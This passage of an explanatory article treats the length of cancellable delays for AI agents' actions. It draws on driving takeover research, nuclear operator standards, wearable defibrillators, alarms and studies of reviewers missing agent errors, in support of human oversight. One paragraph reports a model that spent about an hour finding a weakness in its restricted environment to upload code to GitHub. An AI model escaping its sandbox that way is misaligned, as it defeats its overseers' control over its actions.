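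The gain changes slowly near its maximum, so the designer does not need exact figures. But guessing too short is worse than guessing too long. A window 12 seconds shorter than the best one reduces the gain by 17 cents per action, while one 12 seconds longer reduces it by only 6 cents.

Higher stakes justify a longer window, but not in proportion. If an error costs $2,000 instead of $200, the best window is about 41 seconds, less than twice as long. By then over 99% of the reviewers who will cancel have done so, and waiting longer would catch very few more. This result depends on the exponential curve. If some reviewers are away from their desks, there will be a second group of cancellations when they return, and a very costly error may justify waiting for them.

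### Why a longer delay cannot replace attention

In the last column of the table, a person would recognise only one error in twenty, and every window loses money. The best window that allows any cancellations is just under 4 seconds, and it costs about 2 cents more per action than it saves. With these figures, a must be at least 7.5% for any window to save more than it costs.

Giving reviewers more time may not help if they miss most errors. The window length T affects the gain only through F(T), which describes how soon people cancel the errors they recognise. If the notice leaves out the fact that would reveal an error, or the reviewer doesn't know enough to see it, a longer window only increases the loss from waiting.

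Reviewers may not be able to tell that a is low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish working from faulty code. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to estimate a.

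The formula also leaves out the reviewer's own time. If reading each notice takes 5 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, that adds about 8 cents per action and reduces the best gain from $0.70 to about $0.62. The best length is still 22 seconds, because this cost is the same for a window of any length. But if the gain from a window is small, this cost can outweigh it.

### Adding false cancellations

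People also cancel correct actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the potential harm of an incorrect intervention beside the harm of not intervening. To include it, let f be the chance that a reviewer cancels a correct action and k the cost of doing so. If false cancellations come as quickly as justified ones, the net gain becomes:

`G(T) = [p·a·L − (1 − p)·f·k]·F(T) − c·T`

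Suppose reviewers cancel 2% of correct actions, and each mistaken cancellation costs $5 because someone has to investigate and resubmit the action. The best window then shortens only slightly, to about 21 seconds, and the gain falls from $0.70 to about $0.61.

The cost changes only slightly, even though reviewers interrupt many actions. In 10,000 actions, reviewers with unlimited time would cancel 50 wrong actions and 198 correct ones, so about four in five cancellations would be mistakes. If each mistake cost $43 instead of $5, a window of any length would cost more than it saved. Reviewers can therefore be much more hesitant when people can resubmit a cancelled action with one click than when they have to start again.

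### How many windows are open at once

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer gives each action their full attention. If the system proposes 30 actions a minute and holds each for 22 seconds, an average of 11 windows are open at any moment (half an action per second, multiplied by 22 seconds). More will be open during a burst.

Such a rate is realistic. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports a test in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step, or 16 steps a minute. If such agents could continue while their earlier actions waited, two of them would exceed 30 held actions a minute. If each agent had to wait out the window for one action before starting the next, it would take about 13 agents to reach the same rate, and each would spend most of its time waiting.

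A reviewer who needs 10 seconds to judge an action can judge only six a minute. If 30 actions arrive each minute and the other 24 take effect unread, the chance that someone recognises an error falls from 50% to about 10%. The best window is then about 9 seconds, and its net gain is under 3 cents per action. Lengthening the window to a minute would leave 30 windows open at once, but the reviewer wouldn't read any faster.

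Even a rate of six a minute assumes the reviewer is as careful with the last action as with the first. Approval fatigue makes that unlikely, which is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget. In the formula, *a* would then fall as more actions are held, so holding only the three riskiest actions in every 30 could prevent more losses than holding all 30.

An emergency can produce the same overload. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that sets off 5,000 monitoring flags at a company whose staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, the rate Anthropic reports. Clearing the backlog at that pace would take about two years. Reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but how much faster is unclear.

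A response time measured with one notice on an otherwise quiet screen will therefore be too optimistic. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents with AI agents, recommends comparing the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time needed to alert someone and stop the agent. The comparison should be done under a realistic workload, with several agents running at once.

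### How long drivers take to resume control

Few designers of AI agents have measured F(T), but automated driving researchers have measured something similar many times. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then signals the driver to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles on these takeover requests. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

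Across 520 takeover cases in the literature, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another set of 1,143 cases, from four vehicle manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and generally slower when doing mentally demanding side tasks. The review also found that the distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a window based on the average would be too short for many drivers.

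A driver who has made a first input is not necessarily in adequate control. TinyFish, in an article on human review of agents, describes a simulator study of 79 people. Those who had been busy with a text or a video took hold of the wheel again just as quickly as those who had kept their eyes on the road, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research which similarly concluded that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe.

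Liang and colleagues call the time a designer adds for this purpose the takeover buffer. To estimate it, they took the total times that several studies had recommended and subtracted the takeover times. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. TinyFish goes further than the calculation supports when it presents this ratio as the time a person needs before the results become acceptable. The recommendations came from a few studies with different criteria, and the review did not measure recovery directly. One study in the review did test buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that met its target for collisions.

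Researchers recommend total times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, but one study found that drivers still understood their surroundings poorly with that much time. In another study, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15.

Liang and colleagues describe results that improve as drivers are given more time, then level off and slowly worsen. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and they tend to respond later when they have more time. For a cancellable delay, this means that the function F itself can change when the designer changes T. Some people who would respond to a 20-second countdown in 8 seconds may take 30 seconds if they have a minute, and the simple formula will then overstate the benefit of the longer window.

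### The ten-second rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157, from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, sets requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's continuous control. It has been in force since January 2021, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). When the system asks the driver to take over, it has to give them "sufficient time" to do so safely, but the regulation does not set a single number of seconds for every situation. The system must strengthen its warning within 4 seconds of the request. If the driver does not respond, it may begin an automatic stop no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, unless a severe failure requires it to act immediately.

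The takeover research shows that people sometimes need more than 10 seconds. UNECE can accept this because the car keeps driving during the wait and comes to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. A driver who responds after 12 seconds will find the car braking with its hazard lights on, and can still take over. With a cancellable delay, if someone responds two seconds late, the email has already been sent. Ten seconds may therefore be reasonable before a safe stop but too short before an irreversible action.

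For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. At the highest permitted speed of 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres during a 10-second wait. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for this stop, takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. Unless the car slows down during the wait, the request has to come about 19 seconds and more than 500 metres before the event. Similarly, if an agent's task must finish or stop by a deadline, the designer has to subtract the time needed to reach a safe state before deciding how long people may take to respond.

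UNECE also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. If the car has not detected at least two separate signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over.

### Response times in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear engineers work with minutes instead of seconds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, use the American standard of 1994 to calculate when a plant's safety analysis may assume that operators have acted. The standard allows separate times for diagnosing the problem and for carrying out the response, based on simulator measurements and estimates at the 95% level. For a response that needs a single manipulation, the times are:

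| Type of event | Diagnosis | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 5 min | 2 min | 7 min |
| Infrequent | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min |
| Very rare and severe | 20 min | 6 min | 26 min |

Each additional manipulation adds a minute. Diagnosis takes more than two-thirds of the total in every row, so moving the control closer to the operator would save little time.

These figures are the minimum times that a plant's design must allow before a safety analysis can count on the operator, as the American Nuclear Society explained in an earlier edition of its standard. The plant has to remain safe without the operator's help until then. The figures do not predict how fast operators will act. Korean safety analyses allow even more time and assume that the operator does nothing for the first 30 minutes, according to Lee and colleagues, who work for a company that designs nuclear plants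 and argue that this is excessively cautious. The standard's current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limits of manual actions.

Operators can respond incorrectly even when they have enough time. *Item B-17*, from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), describes a 1982 analysis that used assumed failure rates of 1 in 100 for trained operators during the stressful early period of an emergency, 1 in 1,000 for operators later on, and 1 in 10,000 for automatic controls. These were planning assumptions, and the regulator called the uncertainties in the analysis very large. But they suggest that a designer should not expect F(T) to reach 100%, however long the window is.

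### Applying these times to an agent's action

The number of seconds drivers need is a poor guide to how long a reviewer needs. Drivers have practised steering and braking for years, and they can see much of what they need through the windscreen. A reviewer who receives a notice about a payment may have to read the invoice and look up the supplier before they can decide. Someone sending an email in Gmail can manage with a few seconds because they wrote the message and already know what it should contain.

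Drivers need the takeover buffer because they have to control a moving car after they respond, but a reviewer who has pressed Cancel has nothing left to stabilise, so it would be wrong to add two or three times the response time after the click. The driving studies also found a delay in understanding. Reviewers have this delay too, but it comes before the click, while they work out what the agent is proposing.

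A designer can use this difference by adding a "Keep waiting" button beside Cancel. Pressing it would stop the timer and turn the cancellable delay into an approval gate. The person then needs only enough time to notice the action and become suspicious, because they can examine it after the timer has stopped. The window for other actions can therefore be shorter, provided that people do not press the button so often that a backlog develops.

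For complicated actions, the nuclear figures are the closer comparison. Someone deciding whether an agent should replace the software on several servers has to diagnose a system, which may take minutes even with good information. An office reviewer may have none of the alarms, written procedures and regular training that a control-room crew has for this work. If the harm from delay limits such a decision to 30 seconds, an approval gate is more suitable.

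The findings from driving and nuclear research also apply only when something signals the problem, but each step in a harmful sequence of agent actions may look acceptable on its own. In a post on models that work for hours or longer, OpenAI describes one that spent about an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment so that it could upload code to GitHub. The company concludes that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to follow the intent of a long task. When an error is visible only across many steps, a is close to zero for each one, so the formula gives no reason to delay any single step. The designer could instead hold the last step before the work leaves the company's systems and show the reviewer the whole sequence.

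### Measuring your own response times

An organisation can get better figures than any of these by recording how long its own reviewers take. Oak Ridge National Laboratory did this for nuclear operators by putting 24 groups through ten exercises in a control-room simulator that automatically recorded their response times and errors. An agent's executor already logs most of the same information.

However, the log only includes cancellations made before the window closed, so it can make people seem faster to respond than they are. If the response times in the worked example were real and the company used a ten-second window, the recorded cancellations would take only 5.3 seconds on average. Ten seconds would seem like plenty, even though 37% of the people who wanted to cancel were too late. To avoid this, the executor should also record cancellation attempts made after the commit, and the company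 should sometimes test a much longer window on actions that can safely wait.

Estimating *a* requires errors that the company already knows about. Pistillo and colleagues propose placing deliberate flaws among the agent's real work and counting how many get past the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. For a cancellable delay, the company could add fictitious payments with wrong account numbers, which the executor would never send, and record which ones reviewers cancelled and how quickly. The results will probably be too favourable, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. If reviewers catch few of the planted errors even so, the company should improve the notice or use an approval gate before it considers a longer window.

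## Comparing the length with windows already in use

Some cancellable delays have been in use long enough to show how people respond to them. The best-documented example is the wearable defibrillator, a vest that gives the heart an electric shock when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. The vest sounds an alarm first, and a patient who is awake can hold off the shock.

### A shock that the patient can hold off

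Doctors prescribe the vest to people whose risk of sudden cardiac death is high but may be temporary, such as in the weeks after a heart attack. Its electrodes monitor the heart for two rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia, the lower chambers beat much too fast, and some patients stay awake. In ventricular fibrillation, the chambers quiver without pumping blood, and the patient passes out within seconds. A shock can stop either rhythm, but it is painful and often traumatic for someone who is awake.

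*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps before a shock from the LifeVest, a wearable defibrillator made by ZOLL. The device takes 5 to 6 seconds to recognise a dangerous rhythm and another 10 seconds to confirm it. It then gives at least 30 seconds of alarms, which include vibration, a siren and a spoken warning to bystanders. Reek, Burri and colleagues, in *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, put the median time from the start of the rhythm to the shock at about 45 seconds. The five patients listed in *Therapy optimization in patients with heart failure* received their shocks after 46 to 69 seconds.

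Doctors can set a wearable defibrillator's time to treatment separately for each rhythm: 60 to 180 seconds for tachycardia and 25 to 40 seconds for fibrillation. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual settings at the Charité hospital in Berlin were 60 and 25 seconds. The difference makes sense because a patient in fibrillation has no circulation and almost certainly cannot press anything, so waiting is dangerous and has little benefit. A patient in tachycardia may be awake, and the rhythm may stop by itself.

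The patient can delay the shock only by pressing and holding two buttons on opposite sides of the monitor. If the patient lets go, the alarms resume. ZOLL's *Clinical Update* describes a man in tachycardia at 204 beats per minute who used the buttons to delay the shock, then lost consciousness. The vest then shocked him, which ended the tachycardia.

The buttons therefore delay the shock only while the patient keeps showing that they are awake. A "Keep waiting" button, which stops the timer until somebody returns to the decision, would be dangerous here because the patient might press it and then pass out. It suits a payment better, since the reviewer will probably be able to return and the money can stay where it is until then.

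### Why silence means something here

A leaflet from the Heart Rhythm Society calls the alarm a "consciousness test". A person in cardiac arrest cannot respond, so a patient who presses the buttons is not in arrest and does not need the shock yet. If nobody presses them, the patient is more likely to be unconscious, and the case for a shock is stronger than when the alarm began.

In the Swiss registry that Kovacs and colleagues analysed, vests worn by 456 patients made 2,996 recordings in which they had detected an apparent arrhythmia for at least 30 seconds. Only 111 of these, or 3.7%, were ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. Most of the others were artefacts, meaning electrical noise that the device had misclassified as a heart rhythm. But all 17 recordings that ended in a shock showed a real ventricular arrhythmia. With only 17 cases, the true proportion could plausibly be as low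 as about 84%, but even that is far higher than 3.7%.

Patients' responses were only part of the reason, because the vest also keeps analysing the heart's rhythm during the alarms and stops the sequence if the apparent danger passes. In the Berlin study, patients ended 61% of the false alarms and the device ended the other 39%. An executor that holds an agent's action could do the same by checking the conditions throughout the window as well as at the end.

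People can also stay silent when an action should be cancelled. Wäßnig, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk*, followed 6,043 German patients, of whom 94 received shocks for a dangerous rhythm and 26 received shocks they did not need. In 13 of those 26 cases, the device had misread the signal and the patient did not press the buttons that prevent a shock. Another 10 involved a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, which is usually less dangerous. About one in five of the patients who received shocks therefore did not need them, although each could have prevented the shock unless they were unconscious for some other reason.

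The inference also depends on who responds. ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management* (2016) tells emergency staff that only the patient should press the buttons. If a relative pressed them, the device would wrongly register the patient as awake and could hold off a shock that the patient needed.

A patient who does not respond because they have passed out needs the shock more, but an office reviewer who does not respond may be at lunch, which does not make the agent's action more urgent.

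### How often patients use the buttons

*Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Veltmann, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports on the 781 patients in the WEARIT-II-Europe registry, who wore the vest for an average of 75 days. Ten patients received appropriate shocks, for 13 episodes, and two received inappropriate ones. Another 22 pressed the buttons to withhold a shock, in 47 episodes. Patients withheld about three times as many shocks as the vest delivered.

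In 23 of the 47 episodes, the fast rhythm came from the upper chambers, so the patient prevented a mistaken shock. In the other 24, the device had correctly identified sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the patient was tolerating it and it ended without a shock. Similarly, a reviewer may have good reason to cancel an action even when the agent's facts are correct. For instance, the bookkeeper may know that the supplier has agreed to wait for payment.

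The Heart Failure Optimization study found a similar pattern among 1,300 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure. *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* (Veltmann, Duncker and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of them had sustained ventricular arrhythmias in the first 90 days. The vest shocked seven, and the other 17 had used the buttons to hold off the shock. ZOLL sponsored the study and employed two of the people who wrote up the German cohort, but the Swiss registry also found that patients held off the shock in about 80% of real ventricular episodes.

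*Sudden cardiac death while waiting* (Israel, Staudacher and colleagues, 2022) reports that in VEST, the only randomised trial of the vest, 4.5% of the patients assigned to the vest used the buttons to avoid an unnecessary shock, while 0.6% received an inappropriate one. If no patient belongs to both groups, about seven in eight of those who faced an unnecessary shock stopped it. This fraction is a rough estimate of a·F(T), the share of errors that people both recognise and cancel in time, in the formula for a window's net gain.

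A reviewer of an agent's work is unlikely to do as well as these patients. Patients only have to signal that they are awake, which they know without interpreting their heart rhythm. They also receive training. Even so, Israel and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of potential patients cannot operate the vest correctly.

A patient could in principle hold off a shock that they needed. In WEARIT-II-Europe, the vest detected every ventricular arrhythmia and ended every one that it shocked, and the two patients who died during their prescription period died of heart failure and kidney failure. In the German cohort, patients held off shocks in 242 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, all of which ended on their own, some after more than eight minutes. These results are reassuring about patients who stay awake. The man in ZOLL's case eventually needed the shock, and he got it because he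 could no longer hold the buttons.

### The price in false alarms

The vest avoids most wrong shocks because patients respond to its many false alarms. In the Swiss registry, 324 of the 456 patients had at least one alarm over an average of two months, and together they had 10,653. About 1% of the alarms came from real ventricular arrhythmias. The median was three alarms a month, but the mean was 24 because some patients had far more, including 49 who averaged at least one a day.

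Dang and colleagues counted 3,019 false alarms among 134 patients in Berlin. Patients who stopped an alarm by hand pressed the button an average of 1.9 times to do so. Frequent pressing often made the heart beat faster from stress, and the vest sometimes misread a fast normal heartbeat as dangerous. One false alarm may therefore have helped cause the next, although the study did not test this.

Nobody in the Berlin study received an inappropriate shock, so the window appears very successful if judged only by the actions it stopped. However, ten patients gave up the vest early, and frequent false alarms were among their reasons. One man died of sudden cardiac death after he stopped wearing it because of the alarms. Dang and colleagues found no relationship between false alarms and shorter wearing times overall, and Kovacs and colleagues found no difference in daily wear between patients with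 many alarms and patients with few. Most people evidently put up with the alarms, but anyone who stops wearing the vest because of them loses its protection.

In the VEST trial, only 12 of the 48 people who died after being assigned to the vest were wearing it at the time. Arrhythmic deaths were somewhat less common in that group than among the controls (1.6% against 2.4%), but the difference could have been due to chance. Israel and colleagues attribute much of this result to poor compliance. Because the trial tested the whole vest, the effect of the delay can't be separated out. The low rate of use among those who died is still a reason to include people who have switched the system off in the record of a cancellable action, since they no longer appear in the count of errors.

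### Thirty seconds to call off the police

Burglar alarms also have a cancellable delay. When a sensor trips, the control panel reports to a central station, a company that monitors alarms and can ask the police to respond. Under CP-01, the American industry standard for reducing false alarms, the panel delays this report so that the user can cancel it. The default delay is 30 seconds, and installers can set it from 15 to 45 seconds, according to Security Sales' *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control*. The current edition of CP-01 is the Security Industry Association's *Control Panel Standard* (2019).

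*What is the Abort Delay security alarm system feature?*, a page by the control panel manufacturer NAPCO, explains that the delay affects only the report, so the siren sounds immediately. The noise alerts the householder that there is something to cancel, and may also frighten off a burglar. The user cancels by disarming the system, which normally requires a code. If nobody enters the code in time, an intruder is more likely to have set off the alarm than a forgetful owner.

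NAPCO adds that this delay and the entry delay (the time people have to disarm the system after coming in) should not total more than one minute. A designer who makes an agent's action wait several times in a row needs a similar limit on the total, since each wait may look reasonable by itself.

The standard gives fire sensors no abort window, probably because cancelling would be less reliable evidence of a false alarm and a 30-second delay would matter more. If someone with the code cancels a burglar alarm, the supposed intruder was probably the owner, but having the code doesn't show whether there is a fire.

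CP-01 also regulates the exit delay, which gives people time to leave after they arm the system. It lasts 60 seconds by default. If the user chooses to leave without the warning sounds, the standard requires the delay to double for that one exit, so people get more time when the reminder is weaker. Security Sales advises installers to adjust the delay to the building, because employees carrying boxes out of an office may need longer than a family that follows the same routine every day.

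These industry sources give no figures on how many false alarms the abort window prevents. *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2007), a US Department of Justice guide for police, reports that 94% to 98% of the burglar alarms police respond to are false. This proportion can stay high even if the window prevents many false calls. For example, if 1,000 alarms include 20 real burglaries and users cancel half of the 980 false ones, police receive 510 calls instead of 1,000, but 96% of those calls are still false. To judge the window, a researcher would have to compare the number of police visits per alarm system with and without it.

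### The countdown after a car crash

Apple's recent phones and watches can detect a severe car crash and call the emergency services. The device shows an alert and sounds an alarm, then calls after about 20 seconds unless the user cancels. As with the defibrillator, a lack of response suggests that the person may be unconscious, and anyone who is unhurt needs only a moment to cancel.

This reasoning fails if the person does not notice the alarm. In one weekend in January 2023, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received dozens of automatic calls from the devices of skiers who had fallen or stopped suddenly. None of the calls was for a real emergency. An alarm from a phone under thick clothing is easy to miss on a windy slope. The skiers were awake and able to cancel the calls, but the devices could not distinguish their lack of response from that of an unconscious driver.

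Skiers who cancelled in time never reached a dispatcher, so the dispatch records include only the failures. Outsiders cannot calculate how often people cancel in time unless the company that runs the countdown publishes the number of cancelled calls.

Someone who notices the emergency call only after it has connected can still stay on the line and explain that they don't need help. This takes up a dispatcher's time but may save sending an ambulance. AI agents that contact outside organisations could have a similar way to correct a message after sending it.

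### Timelocks that last for days

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People who hold the service's tokens vote on changes to the program. After a change passes, a timelock often keeps it in a public queue for a fixed period before anyone can put it into effect. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, has used a two-day timelock.

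Anyone can read the queued change, but few people can cancel it. On Compound, the person who made the proposal can cancel it, while other services give this power to a small committee. Everyone else can still use the delay to withdraw their money, so it protects people who cannot stop the change, provided that they hear about it and can leave.

In July 2024, a group of large token holders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into an investment product that the group had promoted. Other holders called it an attack. Compound's program would have carried out the transfer after a two-day delay, but the proposer cancelled it first. The delay helped only because it gave opponents time to reach an agreement with the proposer, who was the only person able to cancel the transfer.

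A change that Compound's voters approved in September 2021 went worse. It contained a programming error that nobody caught during the vote or the timelock. When the change took effect, the service began to give some users far too many tokens, putting tens of millions of dollars' worth at risk. The correction had to go through the same public process, which delayed it by about a week. Designers can avoid this problem by letting an operator pause a system immediately while keeping the delay for changes that start something new.

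### The four windows side by side

| System | What starts the wait | Length | Who can cancel | If nobody cancels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable defibrillator | A rhythm that looks dangerous | At least 30 s of alarms, about 45 s from the start of the rhythm | The patient, by holding two buttons | The vest gives a shock | Patients hold off most unnecessary shocks but face many false alarms |
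| Burglar alarm | A tripped sensor, except for fire | 30 s by default, 15 to 45 s allowed | Anyone who can disarm the system | The panel reports to the central station | Nearly all the alarms that reach the police are false, and the window's own effect is unknown |
| Crash detection | Movement that resembles a severe crash | About 20 s | Whoever has the phone or watch | The device calls the emergency services | Skiers missed the alarm, and successful cancellations go uncounted |
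| Compound's timelock | A vote in favour of a change | 2 days | The proposer | The change can take effect | The proposer withdrew a disputed transfer in 2024, but an error got through in 2021 |

These lengths differ partly because waiting does more harm in some cases than in others. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait two days, but a software change usually can. The stakes do not explain the difference, since a life-or-death decision takes less than a minute while a change to a lending program takes days.

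The rest depends on what the person has to find out before cancelling. The patient knows they are awake, the householder knows who set off the alarm, and the driver knows whether they are hurt. They need time to notice the warning and reach the control, but hardly any to investigate. Gmail's five-second window can work for the same reason. Compound's voters have to read and understand a program, and in 2021 this took more skill or attention than they could bring to it in two days. The 30 minutes OpenAI's staff have to rule out a false alarm are also for investigation, so they are a poor precedent for a quick yes-or-no question.

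For an agent's payment, 30 seconds may be enough if the bookkeeper is at the screen and only has to recognise whether anyone ordered the goods. If the invoice gives a new account number, the bookkeeper has to phone the supplier to check it. A countdown of seconds doesn't leave time for that call, so the payment should wait until somebody has made it.

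## Getting a person to notice and cancel in time

Thirty seconds may be enough for a bookkeeper to stop a wrong payment, but only if they see the notice, realise the payment is wrong and are willing to cancel it. Any of these conditions can fail even when plenty of time remains.

Some agents give people no usable time to cancel an action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, links 54 of 60 incidents in one group to people getting a chance to intervene late or never. Research on air traffic control, cockpits and AI agents helps explain why people who do have time to cancel don't use it.

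### Too early to justify, too late to help

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, with controllers stepping in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this controller role before the system existed. They gathered four working air traffic controllers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher and a pilot around a static radar picture, and gave them mocked-up pages of the future rules. In the incident they describe most fully, two streams of traffic are about to cross when one aircraft loses its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, just after announcing a climb. The group had no hard time limit.

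One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft. Another objected that this would be "a mad scramble", and a third said it might space the traffic twice as far apart as necessary. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would swamp a busy controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft could push them into conflict with those behind, and a general warning would be of little use while nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The controllers agreed on none of these options and left the problem to the pilots.

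Dekker and Woods call the controllers' situation a double bind. If controllers intervene early, they have little evidence to justify restrictions and must restrict many aircraft because they cannot tell which ones are in danger. If they wait, they have better evidence but little time, and must take detailed control of a few aircraft while the situation gets worse. The study shows that experienced people can hesitate without a countdown, but because it used only six people and a static picture, it cannot show how often real controllers would get stuck.

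An alarm with a fixed threshold does not remove the dilemma, because designers typically set it to go off too early or too late. It also responds to anomalies, when the supervisor needs to know about exceptions. Dekker and Woods define an anomaly as a departure from what people expect of the process, and an exception as a case where whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping. An agent that receives an error message has met an anomaly. It may fix the problem in its next step, or it may start looking for a way around a security check, and the supervisor has to judge which. Dekker and Woods propose that the automation continuously report how much effort it needs to stay on course. For an agent, the notice could show that this is the third attempt at the action and that the first two failed for lack of permission.

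A cancellable delay eases the double bind when holding an action causes little disruption. The controllers were reluctant to act early partly because doing so would have disrupted a whole region's traffic, whereas holding one email for ten minutes usually inconveniences one recipient. The double bind remains just as strong when the only available control stops the agent and discards an afternoon's work.

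### Consenting to a plan that contains a conflict

The airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* preferred automation that waits for their consent. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control), and each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation carry out plans they should have refused.

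The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999) define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction makes no sense, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss those where the automation did more than they expected.

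Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that some flight computers delete all the stored altitude restrictions when the pilot selects a new runway, because the restrictions may no longer apply. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to observe them. Pilots check that the runway has changed and often do not look for the deletion. Olson calls this expectation-based monitoring. People look where they expect a change, so they are likely to miss any other changes the computer makes.

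The same habit is risky with agents, because their extra steps can do more damage than the requested one. Suppose a user asks an agent to remind a customer about an invoice, and the agent also extends the customer's credit. A reviewer looking for the reminder will find it and may stop reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners look harder at requests that seem risky or unexpected. But they can't react to the unexpected part unless they see it.

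Telling reviewers to distrust the automation may not help. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that pilots' low trust in the automated systems contributed to poor detection, as did their high trust in air traffic control. Their main difficulty was that they could not predict what the automation would do, and the displays did too little to show them.

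These pilots had to consent before anything happened. A cancellable delay requires less of the reviewer, since the action goes ahead if they do nothing, and it is unlikely to catch more errors than an approval gate that shows the same information.

### Automation bias under a deadline

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Experiments have not confirmed the expectation that a countdown would make it worse.

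Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, because the experts relied more heavily on the AI when short of time.

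Some of the earlier experiments that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, and others found that they rely less. The results also depend on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the answer.

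A bookkeeper reviewing familiar invoices is closer to the experts, so a countdown won't necessarily make every decision a snap judgment. But the pathologists had already formed their own opinion of each image, while a reviewer usually sees the agent's answer first and has nothing to compare it with. For large payments, the company could ask the bookkeeper to enter the amount and account number from the invoice before seeing the agent's proposal. That takes longer than a short window allows, so it belongs in an approval gate.

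### Checking the agent's work and still missing the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the study in which 36 people felt confident while missing a coding agent's defects. Each participant used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the test despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants had no time limit and knew that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

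Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain the result, but they often chose the wrong check. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

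Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If an error takes minutes of testing to expose, a person can't catch it in a 30-second window, however good the notice is.

Attention also seemed to fade quickly after a success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, reviewers of a good agent will be prone to miss its errors, because the previous action will almost always have been correct.

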